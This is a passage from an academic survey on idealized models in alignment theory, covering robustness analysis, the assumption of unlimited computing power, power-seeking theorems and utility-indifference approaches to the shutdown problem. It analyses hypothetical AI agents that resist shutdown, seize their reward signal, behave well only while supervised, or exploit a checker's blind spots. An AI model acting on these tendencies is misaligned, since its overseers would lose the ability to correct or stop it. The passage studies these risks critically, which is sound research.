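Some false assumptions always remain. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova distinguish relative from absolute robustness. A result is relatively robust when modellers have tested some of the questionable assumptions, and absolutely robust when they have replaced all of them and the result also follows from true assumptions. The two argue that only absolute robustness can confirm anything. Until modellers achieve it, an untested assumption could be producing the result that they attribute to the models' shared core.

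One of their cases comes from auction theory. Suppose two bidders each know what an item is worth to them, and the two values are independent, with any amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. If both bid as the theory recommends, a sealed-bid auction raises about 33 on average, whether the winner pays their own bid or the loser's. This is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem, which covers many kinds of auction. The equivalence fails, however, when one bidder's valuation depends on what another bidder knows, as happens when bidders are all guessing at the resale price.

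Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that the auction case doesn't count against their view. A robust theorem connects a core to a result, and in the auction case modellers have learned that the result needs a core assumption that is often false. Learning this can be useful in itself. Similarly, economists know that the theorem that ideal markets are efficient rests on false assumptions, and they use it to find out which features of real markets make them inefficient.

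They also reject the demand for absolute robustness, because only reality itself could meet it. A calculation that used $6.6536 \times 10^{-11}$ for the gravitational constant, when the accepted value was $6.6738 \times 10^{-11}$, would contain a false assumption, but it would still represent gravity. This is a good reason not to insist that every assumption be true. It is a weaker reason to accept assumptions that nobody has tested, because a physicist can work out how little an error of 0.3 percent matters, while modellers cannot do the same for an assumption they have never varied.

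Part of the disagreement is over how much confidence robustness is supposed to provide. Lehtinen distinguishes incremental confirmation, which is any rise in a hypothesis's probability, from absolute confirmation, which requires a high final probability. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 to 20 percent confirms it incrementally, though the hypothesis is still probably false. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that high absolute confidence would require modellers to show that the result is independent of every false assumption. The critics are therefore right to object if defenders claim that robustness alone makes a theorem probable while some of its false assumptions are still untested, but wrong if they mean that partial testing is worthless.

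Houkes and Vaesen argue that the problem arises before any testing, when the modeller decides which family of models to consider. Agreement within a family chosen in advance does not make that family more credible, as their example of the frictionless plane showed. If the modeller sets no limits, agreement may only reflect which models have been examined so far, and the demand for a complete list applies again.

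Their main example applies the mathematics of competing species to competing technologies. In simulations from 1995, Pier Paolo Saviotti and G. S. Mani found that where competition is strong, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. The result held over a range of growth rates and strengths of interaction. Even if mobile phone designs did disappear that fast, it would be premature to conclude that competition is responsible, because other models of how technologies spread leave competition out. One of them, the Bass model, divides consumers into innovators, who try new products, and imitators, who copy other people. It might explain the same turnover, and varying the growth rates in Saviotti and Mani's model would not reveal this.

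The opposite mistake is to assume that a result cannot occur where the core is absent. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model produces segregated neighbourhoods from people's mild preference for neighbours of their own race. Lehtinen (2026) points out that racist city planning could also have been enough to segregate real cities. The model produces segregation without planners, but planners may still have been a cause in those cities.

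### Support from a neighbouring result

A robust result may gain empirical support indirectly, through observations of another result. Lehtinen borrows an example from Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. The theory of continental drift implies that the magnetic poles have moved relative to the continents and that the climate of each piece of land has changed. Streaks in the lava on the ocean floor are evidence for the first claim. They also support the claim about climate, even though it isn't about lava, because both claims follow from the same theory.

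In an idealized model, unlike a theory of this sort, one set of assumptions might produce the observed result while another produces the prediction. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* (2018) uses robustness to address this problem in climate models, and Lehtinen's 2026 paper develops the idea further. The models reproduce past warming, which scientists have measured, and predict more warming in the future, which nobody can measure yet. If both results hold when the treatment of clouds and ice changes, it becomes more likely that both come from what the models share, including the effect of carbon dioxide. The temperature record then gives the forecast more support.

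Robustness can also show which of a model's failures cast doubt on its other predictions. The climate models behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change underestimated how fast Arctic summer sea ice would melt. That failure counted against their other predictions while nobody knew which assumptions had caused it. If a later model treats sea ice differently, gets the melting right and still predicts the same warming, the error can be attributed to the old treatment of ice, and the warming forecast recovers some of its support.

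On this view, agreement among models helps only when there is existing evidence whose support it can extend to the prediction. Lehtinen (2015) states that agreement among several models on a prediction confirms nothing by itself. To defend a robust prediction this way, an alignment theorist would need another result, derived from the same core assumptions, that someone has already observed.

Deriving the same result from another model can even reduce the support for a hypothesis. Climate scientists run their models without the rise in carbon dioxide, and these runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. If the runs had reproduced it, past warming in the models would not have depended on the rise in carbon dioxide, and the temperature record would have given less support to forecasts that depend on carbon dioxide.

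## The case for leaving unrealistic assumptions in place

Some alignment researchers and philosophers of science think that theorists should keep certain false assumptions even when they could replace them. This view challenges a premise of the dispute over robustness analysis, that theorists should replace a false assumption when they can. The alignment researchers mostly defend the assumption that an agent has unlimited computing power, and they argue that dropping it too early makes a problem harder to understand.

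### Chess on an unlimited computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that it had a person inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation determines the next, but a position on the board doesn't determine which move to make, so gears could not choose one.

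In 1950 Claude Shannon, in the first paper on computer chess, described a program that could play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards to find the best move. The list is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No physical computer could finish the search, so Shannon also described weaker programs that look a few moves ahead and judge a position by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

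Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential alignment theorist, uses this history to defend unbounded analysis, the study of what an agent could do with unlimited computing power. He argues that someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with an unlimited computer does not yet understand what the solution has to do. Poe lacked the understanding of chess that Shannon had. Deep Blue's code would not have helped Poe much, because the engineering would have hidden the simple idea of searching through moves. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is still at Poe's stage, since nobody can write a program that would be a well-behaved AI even on an unlimited computer.

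Alpha-beta pruning shows how an unbounded solution can guide a practical one. It stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. Suppose every position offers 30 legal moves and a program looks six moves ahead, three for each side. A full search covers $30^6$ = 729 million lines of play. With the moves in the best order, pruning needs only $2 \cdot 30^3 - 1$ = 53,999 of them and finds a move just as good. Counting pieces is also a shortcut, but it can lead the program to choose the wrong move. Shannon's exhaustive search gives programmers the standard for telling these two shortcuts apart, though other people invented pruning later.

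Yudkowsky also works with idealized models because their exact specifications make criticisms hard to evade. When critics pointed out that AIXI, a fully specified unbounded agent, would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that its inventor had meant something else. He also suggests that agents may come to resemble the ideal as they improve. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem simply to play good moves. The chess example supports his suggestion less than it appears to, because every chess position has a set of best moves for strong programs to converge on. It provides no evidence that the goals of trained agents converge in the same way.

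His remaining reason was that existing AI systems were too limited to show the problems that worried him, such as an agent reasoning about changes to its own code. He wrote that about a decade ago, and it may no longer be true.

### How an idealized problem becomes too easy

Yudkowsky also lists the hazards of unbounded analysis. The most obvious is that nobody can run the code, so errors that testing would expose can survive.

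A theorist can also simplify away the confusing part of the problem. One question in alignment theory is how an agent could design a successor and be confident that it would keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the answer seems easy: simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But an agent that contains an exact simulation of its successor must be larger than the successor. Each generation would then be smaller than the last, so this doesn't answer the original question, which was about agents that improve themselves.

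Yudkowsky turns the complaint into a new requirement that the agent approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, much as one can expect a grandmaster to win without predicting the moves. He then poses the problem for agents that search for proofs about their successors, with no limit on the length of the search. This version is still wildly impractical, but he did not know how to solve it, so it had kept at least one confusing part of the original problem.

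He concedes that the difficulty might come from the use of formal logic and might disappear for agents that reason with probabilities. He says anyone who thinks so should show how. That is a fair challenge, but until someone derives the same difficulty for probabilistic agents, nobody has shown that it comes from self-modification rather than from formal logic.

A theorist can also hide the confusing part in what Yudkowsky calls a residual term. Many models seal the agent off from its environment except for its sensors and motors, so that it cannot damage itself. A real robot could drop an anvil on its own head. To cover such cases, a theorist might write

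$$U = U_{\text{senses}} + U_{\text{self}}$$

where $U_{\text{self}}$ is the expected utility of everything the agent's actions do to its own hardware. If nobody can say how to compute $U_{\text{self}}$, even with an unlimited computer, the equation has only given the problem a name. This is a case of decorative formalism, and Yudkowsky offers a warning sign for it: the paper was very easy to write.

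### What a relaxed problem can establish

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues more explicitly for assuming unlimited resources. Wentworth holds that planning should start with the hard parts of a problem. For example, someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles does not start with the gas stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car the charging stations might determine the whole route. He argues that computing power and data are becoming so cheap that any problem they can solve counts as easy. The hard parts of alignment are therefore the ones that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

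In a comment under the post he describes this as problem relaxation, which means removing a constraint, solving the easier problem and using its solution as a guide to the original. The logic can be put in symbols. Let $S(c)$ be the set of designs that solve a problem using computing power of at most $c$. A design that works within a budget is still available when the budget is unlimited, so

$$S(c) \subseteq S(\infty)$$

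If $S(\infty)$ is empty, then $S(c)$ is empty too, because a problem that can't be solved with unlimited computing power can't be solved with less. But $S(c)$ can be empty even when $S(\infty)$ is not. For example, Shannon's exhaustive search would belong to $S(\infty)$ even if no practical chess program were possible.

Even the valid direction is easy to misapply. The post proposes finding the hard problems by asking what would go wrong if an AI made its predictions by Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the shorter ones. Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that this method may have problems of its own. Some researchers suspect that it would give weight to explanations containing agents who want to manipulate its predictions. Wentworth agreed that the failure of one unbounded algorithm does not make a problem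 hard. Designers with unlimited computing power don't have to use Solomonoff induction, and if avoiding it solves the problem, then the problem was easy. Showing that $S(\infty)$ is empty would require ruling out every design.

In practice nobody does that, and theorists know only that they haven't found a solution. Wentworth is right to call such a problem only a good *candidate* for a hard one. Poe, for example, could not think of any way for a machine to choose a chess move, and he mistook this for proof that there was none.

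The argument also fails when an idealization adds a demand. Suppose two people who have never met want to exchange secrets over a line that a spy can tap. One common encryption method relies on the spy being unable to factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. If everyone has unlimited computing power, the spy can try every factor, and no other method that starts without a shared secret will work either. The idealized problem is therefore impossible to solve, even though the real one has a solution as far as anyone knows. Giving the designers more power can't rule out any solutions, but giving an opponent more power can. Any alignment problem in which one system checks another that may be working against it has this structure.

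Optimality can also be an added demand. Suppose a badly written reward function gives its highest score to a disastrous plan, and the other 999 plans are harmless. A robot that chooses at random among the 100 best-scoring plans picks the disaster 1 percent of the time, while an optimal robot always picks it. Proving that optimal agents misbehave therefore doesn't prove that safe agents are hard to design, because designers can build agents that aren't optimal. The relaxation argument supports letting an agent compute without limit, but not requiring it to find the best action.

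Donald Hobson, who also commented on Wentworth's post, makes a more modest case for assuming unlimited computing power. He thinks the assumption shows researchers which parts of a problem they can solve first. Brute-force search is easier to understand than the efficient methods that replace it, and good finite algorithms often approach some simple infinite one. An unbounded solution is therefore a sensible place to start looking, though the search may fail.

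### Systems stronger or weaker than planned

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed a test for the step from an unbounded solution to a real one. He asks whether a proposal for a safe AI is robust to scale, meaning that it still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the system's abilities differ from what its designers expected.

A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. For example, designers might restrict an AI so that the easiest way to do its task has a side effect they want, but a more capable system could find a way around the restriction. Garrabrant suggests checking a proposal by imagining that the AI really does maximize whatever it is optimizing for.

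Scaling down is the greater danger for a design that was developed assuming unlimited computing power. Garrabrant's example is a system that acts only when it predicts that people would approve. It might be safe if its predictions were perfect. But if a decision depends on a chain of 100 predictions, each right 99 percent of the time with independent errors, the whole chain is right only $0.99^{100} \approx 37$ percent of the time. Garrabrant doesn't expect such a system to keep working when it is weaker, but he wants it to fail without doing something terrible.

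He also considers relative scale, where one part of a system outgrows another. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, a suggester that improves faster may learn to exploit the checker's blind spots. Assuming that both have unlimited power hides this risk because it removes the difference in their abilities.

In robustness analysis terms, this is a search for parameter robustness, where the parameter is capability and the result is safe behaviour. Garrabrant accepts that developers may rely on systems that fail the test, but he wants them to know when they are doing so and to be careful about making those systems more powerful.

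### Explaining without correcting

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) makes a more ambitious case for keeping false assumptions than Weisberg's minimalist idealization does. It argues that a minimal model's explanatory power comes from a separate account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale despite differences in detail, not from certain features the model shares with real systems.

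In a simple random walk, a walker flips a coin before each step and moves one metre left or right. After 10,000 steps the typical distance from the start (the root mean square) is $\sqrt{10000} = 100$ metres, and the possible end points form a bell curve. A second walker stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two metres either way. The typical distance is again 100 metres, and the curve has almost the same shape. The central limit theorem guarantees a bell curve for a huge range of stepping rules, so the coin-flip model can explain the spread of things that move by other rules. The theorem has conditions, though, and the pattern breaks down if very long jumps are common enough.

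Physicists call a group of systems that share such large-scale behaviour a universality class. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system when both belong to the same class. Meeting this standard takes more than robustness analysis usually provides. Three agreeing models are only a sample, whereas a proof about a universality class covers every member and so provides the complete list that Levins's argument needed.

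Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, disputes the philosophical part of this argument. Batterman and Rice rely on the renormalization group, a technique that shows which small-scale details stop mattering at larger scales. Povich argues that the technique cannot by itself answer the questions they use it to answer, and that shared features can be explanatory after all. An alignment theorist doesn't need to take a side, because both sides expect some reason to think that the omitted details are irrelevant. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetability may be the closest the field has to such a reason, since it covers a whole class of decision procedures. Proving that optimal agents and trained neural networks belong to the same class would be far harder.

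Luo and Chua reject the stronger claim, which they attribute to the philosopher Angela Potochnik, that some idealizations need no checking. They agree that scientists may keep an idealization permanently because the simpler model is easier to use or explains more. But they argue that someone still has to show that the model is close enough to something more realistic for the purpose at hand, and they describe several ways to do this.

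One is to vary a parameter. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no force on each other. The van der Waals equation adds a constant $a$ for the forces and $b$ for the size of the molecules:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Setting both constants to zero restores the ideal law. With standard values for nitrogen, the two equations differ by less than 0.1 percent for a mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 25 litres. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure about 4 percent too high. People can keep using the ideal law, now that they know where it goes wrong.

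When no suitable parameter exists, theorists can look for the same feature in a different kind of model. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them were artefacts of the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur without it. Their theorems needed a new assumption, that there are surfaces from which light cannot escape outwards. Later work showed that such surfaces form under quite general conditions.

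Luo and Chua's remaining method compares a model's successive versions with measurements. They apply it to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that philosophers often cite as a minimal model. Most physicists thought it irrelevant to real magnets when it appeared in 1920. Physicists came to value it in the 1960s, when experiments near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable gave a value of about 4.2 for a certain exponent. Older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model predicted 5.2. The Ising model's error was only slightly smaller, but later refinements and experiments brought its prediction and the measured value closer together. Physicists did not trust this minimal model until they had compared it with data, which counts against the idea that such models can do without correction.

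The most direct way to check a theorem that assumes unlimited computing power is to vary the computing power. A theorist can give the agent a finite budget, increase it, and see whether and how quickly the agent's behaviour approaches the ideal. It may never do so. In physics, Luo and Chua note that some energies do not approach their flat-space values as the cosmological constant, which curves empty space, shrinks towards zero. If an agent's behaviour jumped in the same way at infinite computing power, the theorem would be true only of agents that nobody can build.

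## Power-seeking when agents are not optimal

The theorem that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Researchers have since derived similar results for agents that choose imperfectly and for agents that acquire their goals in training, which makes it possible to check how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

### The original theorem

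Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for finite MDPs in which the agent sees the full state and each state has a fixed reward. The result applies to policies that maximize long-run average reward, the limiting case as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

"Most" here refers to a comparison between two groups of reassignments, where a reassignment is any way of redistributing a reward function's rewards among the states. The first group makes it optimal only to end up in "off", and the second makes it optimal only to end up elsewhere. If the agent can also reach some other state and stay there, the second group is at least as large as the first. If it can reach two or more such states, the second group is strictly larger for at least some reward functions. Reassignments that make both outcomes optimal belong to neither group, so both groups are empty for a reward function that gives every state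 the same reward.

The result covers where the agent ends up, not the states it passes through on the way. For example, a robot may well pause in the middle of a room, even though it tends not to stay there forever. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere must have avoided shutdown entirely.

A companion result holds at every discount rate but needs stricter conditions on the environment. The futures available after one action must contain a relabelled copy of those available after the other, and the agent must have no other way to reach either set. The shutdown result depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the junction in the corridor example also has a reward, and the robot cares only about its next state. It then compares "off" with the junction and goes right in half of the arrangements, however many docks lie beyond.

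Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average value that an optimal agent could get from it across many reward functions. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a very patient robot has power 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 at the junction, because 2/3 is the expected value of the larger of two random rewards. The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal. In one of their environments, it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

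### Replacing optimality

Suppose one action leads to outcome A, which could be shutdown, and another leads to a choice between B and C. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and an optimal agent takes the second action in four of them, as in the corridor.

Now let the agent choose among outcomes by a softmax rule, which favours high rewards without always picking the highest. It picks outcome $o$ with probability

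$$p(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)/T}}{e^{r(A)/T} + e^{r(B)/T} + e^{r(C)/T}}$$

where $r(o)$ is the reward of the outcome and the temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. Write $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities that go with the three rewards. Each reward belongs to A in two of the six arrangements, so the average probability of A is

$$\frac{2p_0 + 2p_1 + 2p_2}{6} = \frac13$$

The result does not depend on the temperature, so a nearly random agent takes the second action 2/3 of the time on average, just as an optimal one does.

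The result changes if the randomness enters at the first action. An agent that tosses a coin between the two actions takes the second action half the time. An agent that applies the softmax rule to the actions, valuing the second at the better of B and C, falls in between.

It also changes if designers choose the rewards. Suppose they make A the best outcome 90 percent of the time, the middle outcome 5 percent of the time, and the worst 5 percent of the time. The table gives the probability of the second action, with $T = 1$ for both softmax rules.

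| Decision rule | All arrangements equally likely | A best 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 67% | 10% |
| Softmax over outcomes | 67% | 38% |
| Softmax over first actions | 63% | 32% |
| Coin toss between first actions | 50% | 50% |

The first column supports the view that optimality was a tractability assumption. The result requires a symmetry over rewards and an agent that chooses among outcomes, but the agent doesn't have to choose well. In the second column, the optimal agent is the least likely to avoid A. If designers have made shutdown the best outcome, a less reliable agent is more likely to avoid it, so treating optimality as a worst case would be wrong.

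Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for decision procedures that have a parameter, such as a list of rewards. Suppose that whenever the parameter makes the procedure favour A, $n$ reorderings of it make the procedure favour the set {B, C}. Suppose also that the reordered parameters are all ones the procedure could have, and that no two reorderings ever produce the same parameter. Then at least $n$ times as many reorderings favour {B, C} as favour A, because each parameter that favours A yields $n$ that favour {B, C}, and no two parameters that favour A yield the same one. In the example, $n$ is 2 because A's reward can be swapped with B's or with C's.

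This theorem counts the parameters that favour each side but doesn't measure how strongly they favour it. Above a temperature of about 2.1, the agent with a softmax over outcomes favours the second action in all six arrangements, but its average probability of taking that action is still 2/3.

Turner and Tadepalli's condition is easy to meet, but some procedures fail it. One that always picks A does, because no change of parameter redirects it. The theorem's prediction also depends on what the parameter redirects. Their example is the first screen of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If changing the parameter can redirect the procedure among *actions*, the theorem predicts that it will tend to choose one of the other four and die. If changing the parameter can redirect it among *final outcomes*,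 the theorem predicts that it will tend to climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

An agent also needs some competence before changing its rewards can redirect it. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so rearranging the rewards cannot send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, seems easy to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power, though they call extending this to real-world agents speculative. Even if they are right, the theorem only counts parameters and doesn't show which ones designers will choose.

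### The goals that training produces

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the focus on optimal policies long before Turner gave it up. He told Turner in an online exchange that humans with an optimal policy for reproducing would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people actually do. Turner replied that optimal agents are the easier case and a sensible place to start, like modeling a cow as a sphere to see how it rolls downhill. Ngo answered that assuming optimality was more like giving the cow infinite weight, so that the hill falls into the cow.

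Turner also had a better argument. People can see that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody shuts the agent down, so a system much more intelligent than people should be able to see this too, even if it is far from optimal. But Ngo also doubted that the goals an agent learns are distributed like the reward functions one could write down. Training might easily produce agents that follow rules and seldom produce agents that plan towards outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important.

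Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying he had been "very wrong to disagree" about optimal policies and that the error had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning. Retargetability answers Ngo's complaint about optimality, but it does not show which goals training produces.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take up that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. They then consider an agent that can shut down or continue in a new state, and assume it can never return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of unvisited states didn't matter during training, so swapping those rewards between states turns one training-compatible goal into another. By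 the same kind of count as before, if the agent can reach $n$ states that it can keep revisiting, and is patient enough to value the repeated visits, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 percent.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. One is that no reward is negative. Their conclusion depends on this assumption, because in their model an agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can receive the rewards of other states repeatedly. If the corridor robot's three resting places have rewards of −1, −2 and −3, a patient robot shuts down in all six arrangements, since every alternative gives it a negative reward forever. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it never shuts down. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the robot keeps receiving the reward for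 "off" too, and it shuts down in two of the six arrangements with either set of rewards.

They also assume that training picks a training-compatible goal at random. They illustrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, with a game called CoinRun. Agents learned to reach a coin at the end of each level, but when researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. However, the agents applied a familiar goal to unfamiliar levels, and did not behave as if the new states had random rewards. An agent trained to accept shutdown might likewise carry that habit into new situations, and the figure of $n/(n+1)$ would then not apply to it. Experiments on whether trained models resist shutdown test this more directly than counting goals does.

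*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect power-seeking that doesn't assume every unvisited state gets its reward by chance. A system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward, so training would reinforce the goals behind its behaviour. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. The argument still needs a separate reason to think that such goals arise.

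### Whether the theorems support predictions of catastrophe

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems as mathematics but disputes what people infer from them. He says arguments for catastrophe need the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goals to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. He raises five challenges to using the theorems to support this claim.

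Thorstad calls one problem with the argument premise shifting. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which falls far short of taking control of the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad notes that most people want money but few rob banks to get it, because they also care about other people and the law.

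His second challenge is the wise fool problem. The agents in these arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity, but the models represent them with simple states and rewards that leave little room for reasoning about why they shouldn't. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly answers this because it applies to any decision procedure that meets the retargetability condition, however sophisticated. But a system that reasons its way to the same conclusion whatever its parameters would not meet that condition.

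Two further challenges, designer neutrality and amorality, target the symmetry over rewards. Designers choose goals deliberately, and existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. Thorstad imagines an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reordering the values of these acts favour harming her, but nobody would conclude that a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her.

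Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, suggesting that even designers who try to choose well may find it hard to specify reward functions that don't reward harmful power-seeking. In the example above, if designers make A best 90 percent of the time, an optimal agent still avoids it in the other 10 percent of cases, which could be far too often if A is shutting down a dangerous system. That is a good reason for concern, but the 10 percent comes from an assumption about designers, not from the theorem.

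Thorstad finds the same weakness in an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which doesn't count reward functions. In its toy universe, an agent can destroy a useful bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to create a useful bit in another. If the agent values a bit at 1 in the region where humans live and at 3 in another region, it gains 2 each time it moves one out. But designers set these values, and if they make bits in the human region worth 5, the agent moves resources towards humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that even an agent that values the human region would rearrange it in ways humans may not like. Thorstad finds this plausible enough to explore but replies that their theorems don't establish it.

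The remaining challenge, threat durability, is that some of the threats in these models are easy to fix. Thorstad's example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If "off" in the corridor becomes eight connected states in which the robot counts sheep, eight of the ten resting places are on the left, so a patient optimal robot goes left in 80 percent of arrangements.

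Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, which would imply that there is an easy way to keep agents harmless. Their better answer is surely that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike. But the same reasoning applies to the docks. If the difference between dock A and dock B never matters to the robot's goals, there are only two outcomes, and the robot goes right only half the time. The result therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent's goals, so dividing the world into states is not just a modelling convenience.

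Thorstad also relies on work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. As Thorstad reports it, Gallow finds that if one assumes little about designers, agents tend to pursue only keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow doubts that a preference for options would lead an agent to disempower humans, since that might leave it fewer agents to interact with and so fewer options. He also objects that some definitions of power make it useful by definition.

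In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to both philosophers and defends part of the original idea. His agents maximize expected utility in any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and their goals can be any ranking of the final outcomes. In his simplest sense of power, an agent gains power when it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the new set of achievable distributions extends the old one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

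Gallow's complaint about tautology has some force here, because an agent that gains options and loses none can hardly be worse off. Tarsney answers that the results also imply that agents may make sacrifices for power. If an agent expects a utility of 0.5 from its present position and 0.9 from a more powerful one, it should accept up to a 44 percent risk of an outcome worth 0 to reach the more powerful position. Survival also fits the definition, with some idealization, since a living agent could usually produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

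Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, and finds that a suitable version of the result still holds. But he proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will probably do. Suppose there are three outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one expects a utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that wants only one outcome expects 1/2 and 3/5, so it prefers the second. The position that most agents choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

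"Random" means for Tarsney, as for Turner and colleagues, that swapping the outcomes makes no difference to the probabilities of different goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume a similar symmetry for states the agent didn't visit in training, and Turner and Tadepalli count reorderings of parameters. All four results therefore depend on some symmetry over goals or parameters, and their agreement is no evidence that real systems have it. Tarsney says openly that he has given no reason to think the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. (The philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem about shutdown starts from conditions on an agent's preferences and doesn't count goals.)

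Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive under almost any goal, unless the agent expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. If future AI systems live among many rivals of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and prevents them from getting other things they might want, he expects the theorems to be of little use in predicting what they will do.

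## Shutdown indifference and the need for exact balance

The power-seeking theorems concern agents whose goals were not written with shutdown in mind. A designer could instead try to write a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown. The best-known attempt, utility indifference, gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would have gained by continuing. Because the two amounts have to match, the proposal may depend on a knife-edge condition.

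### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They study the problem in miniature, with an agent that has a shutdown button. They want a utility function that meets five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
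2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The utility function $U_N$ scores the normal task, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down. Under the obvious design, which applies $U_S$ after a press and $U_N$ otherwise, the agent has a reason to prevent a press if shutdown is worth less than continuing, and a reason to provoke one if shutdown is worth more. Soares and colleagues warn that, in the second case, an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

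### The compensating term

The idea of balancing the two comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a guard who is ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would stop the guard first, unless it did not care whether the explosives went off. Armstrong connects the explosives to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusts the AI's utility so that both outcomes have the same expected value. The designers do not need to understand the rest of the AI's goals to do this.

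Soares and colleagues apply the same idea to a button that people press. If the agent's first action is $a$, they add this term to $U_S$ after a press:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

If $p$ is the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a)\big) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$$

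The terms in $U_S$ cancel and $p$ disappears, so the agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press. After a press it still shuts down, because $f(a)$ is constant by then and does not affect which second action is best.

### How exact the balance must be

Suppose that shutdown is worth 0 and continuing is worth 100. The compensation should be 100, but someone sets it at 99. The expected utility is now

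$$(1-p) \cdot 100 + p \cdot 99 = 100 - p$$

An agent that can cut $p$ from 0.5 to 0 gains 0.5, so it will do so whenever that means giving up less than 0.5. If the compensation is 101, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 to raise $p$ from 0.5 to 1.

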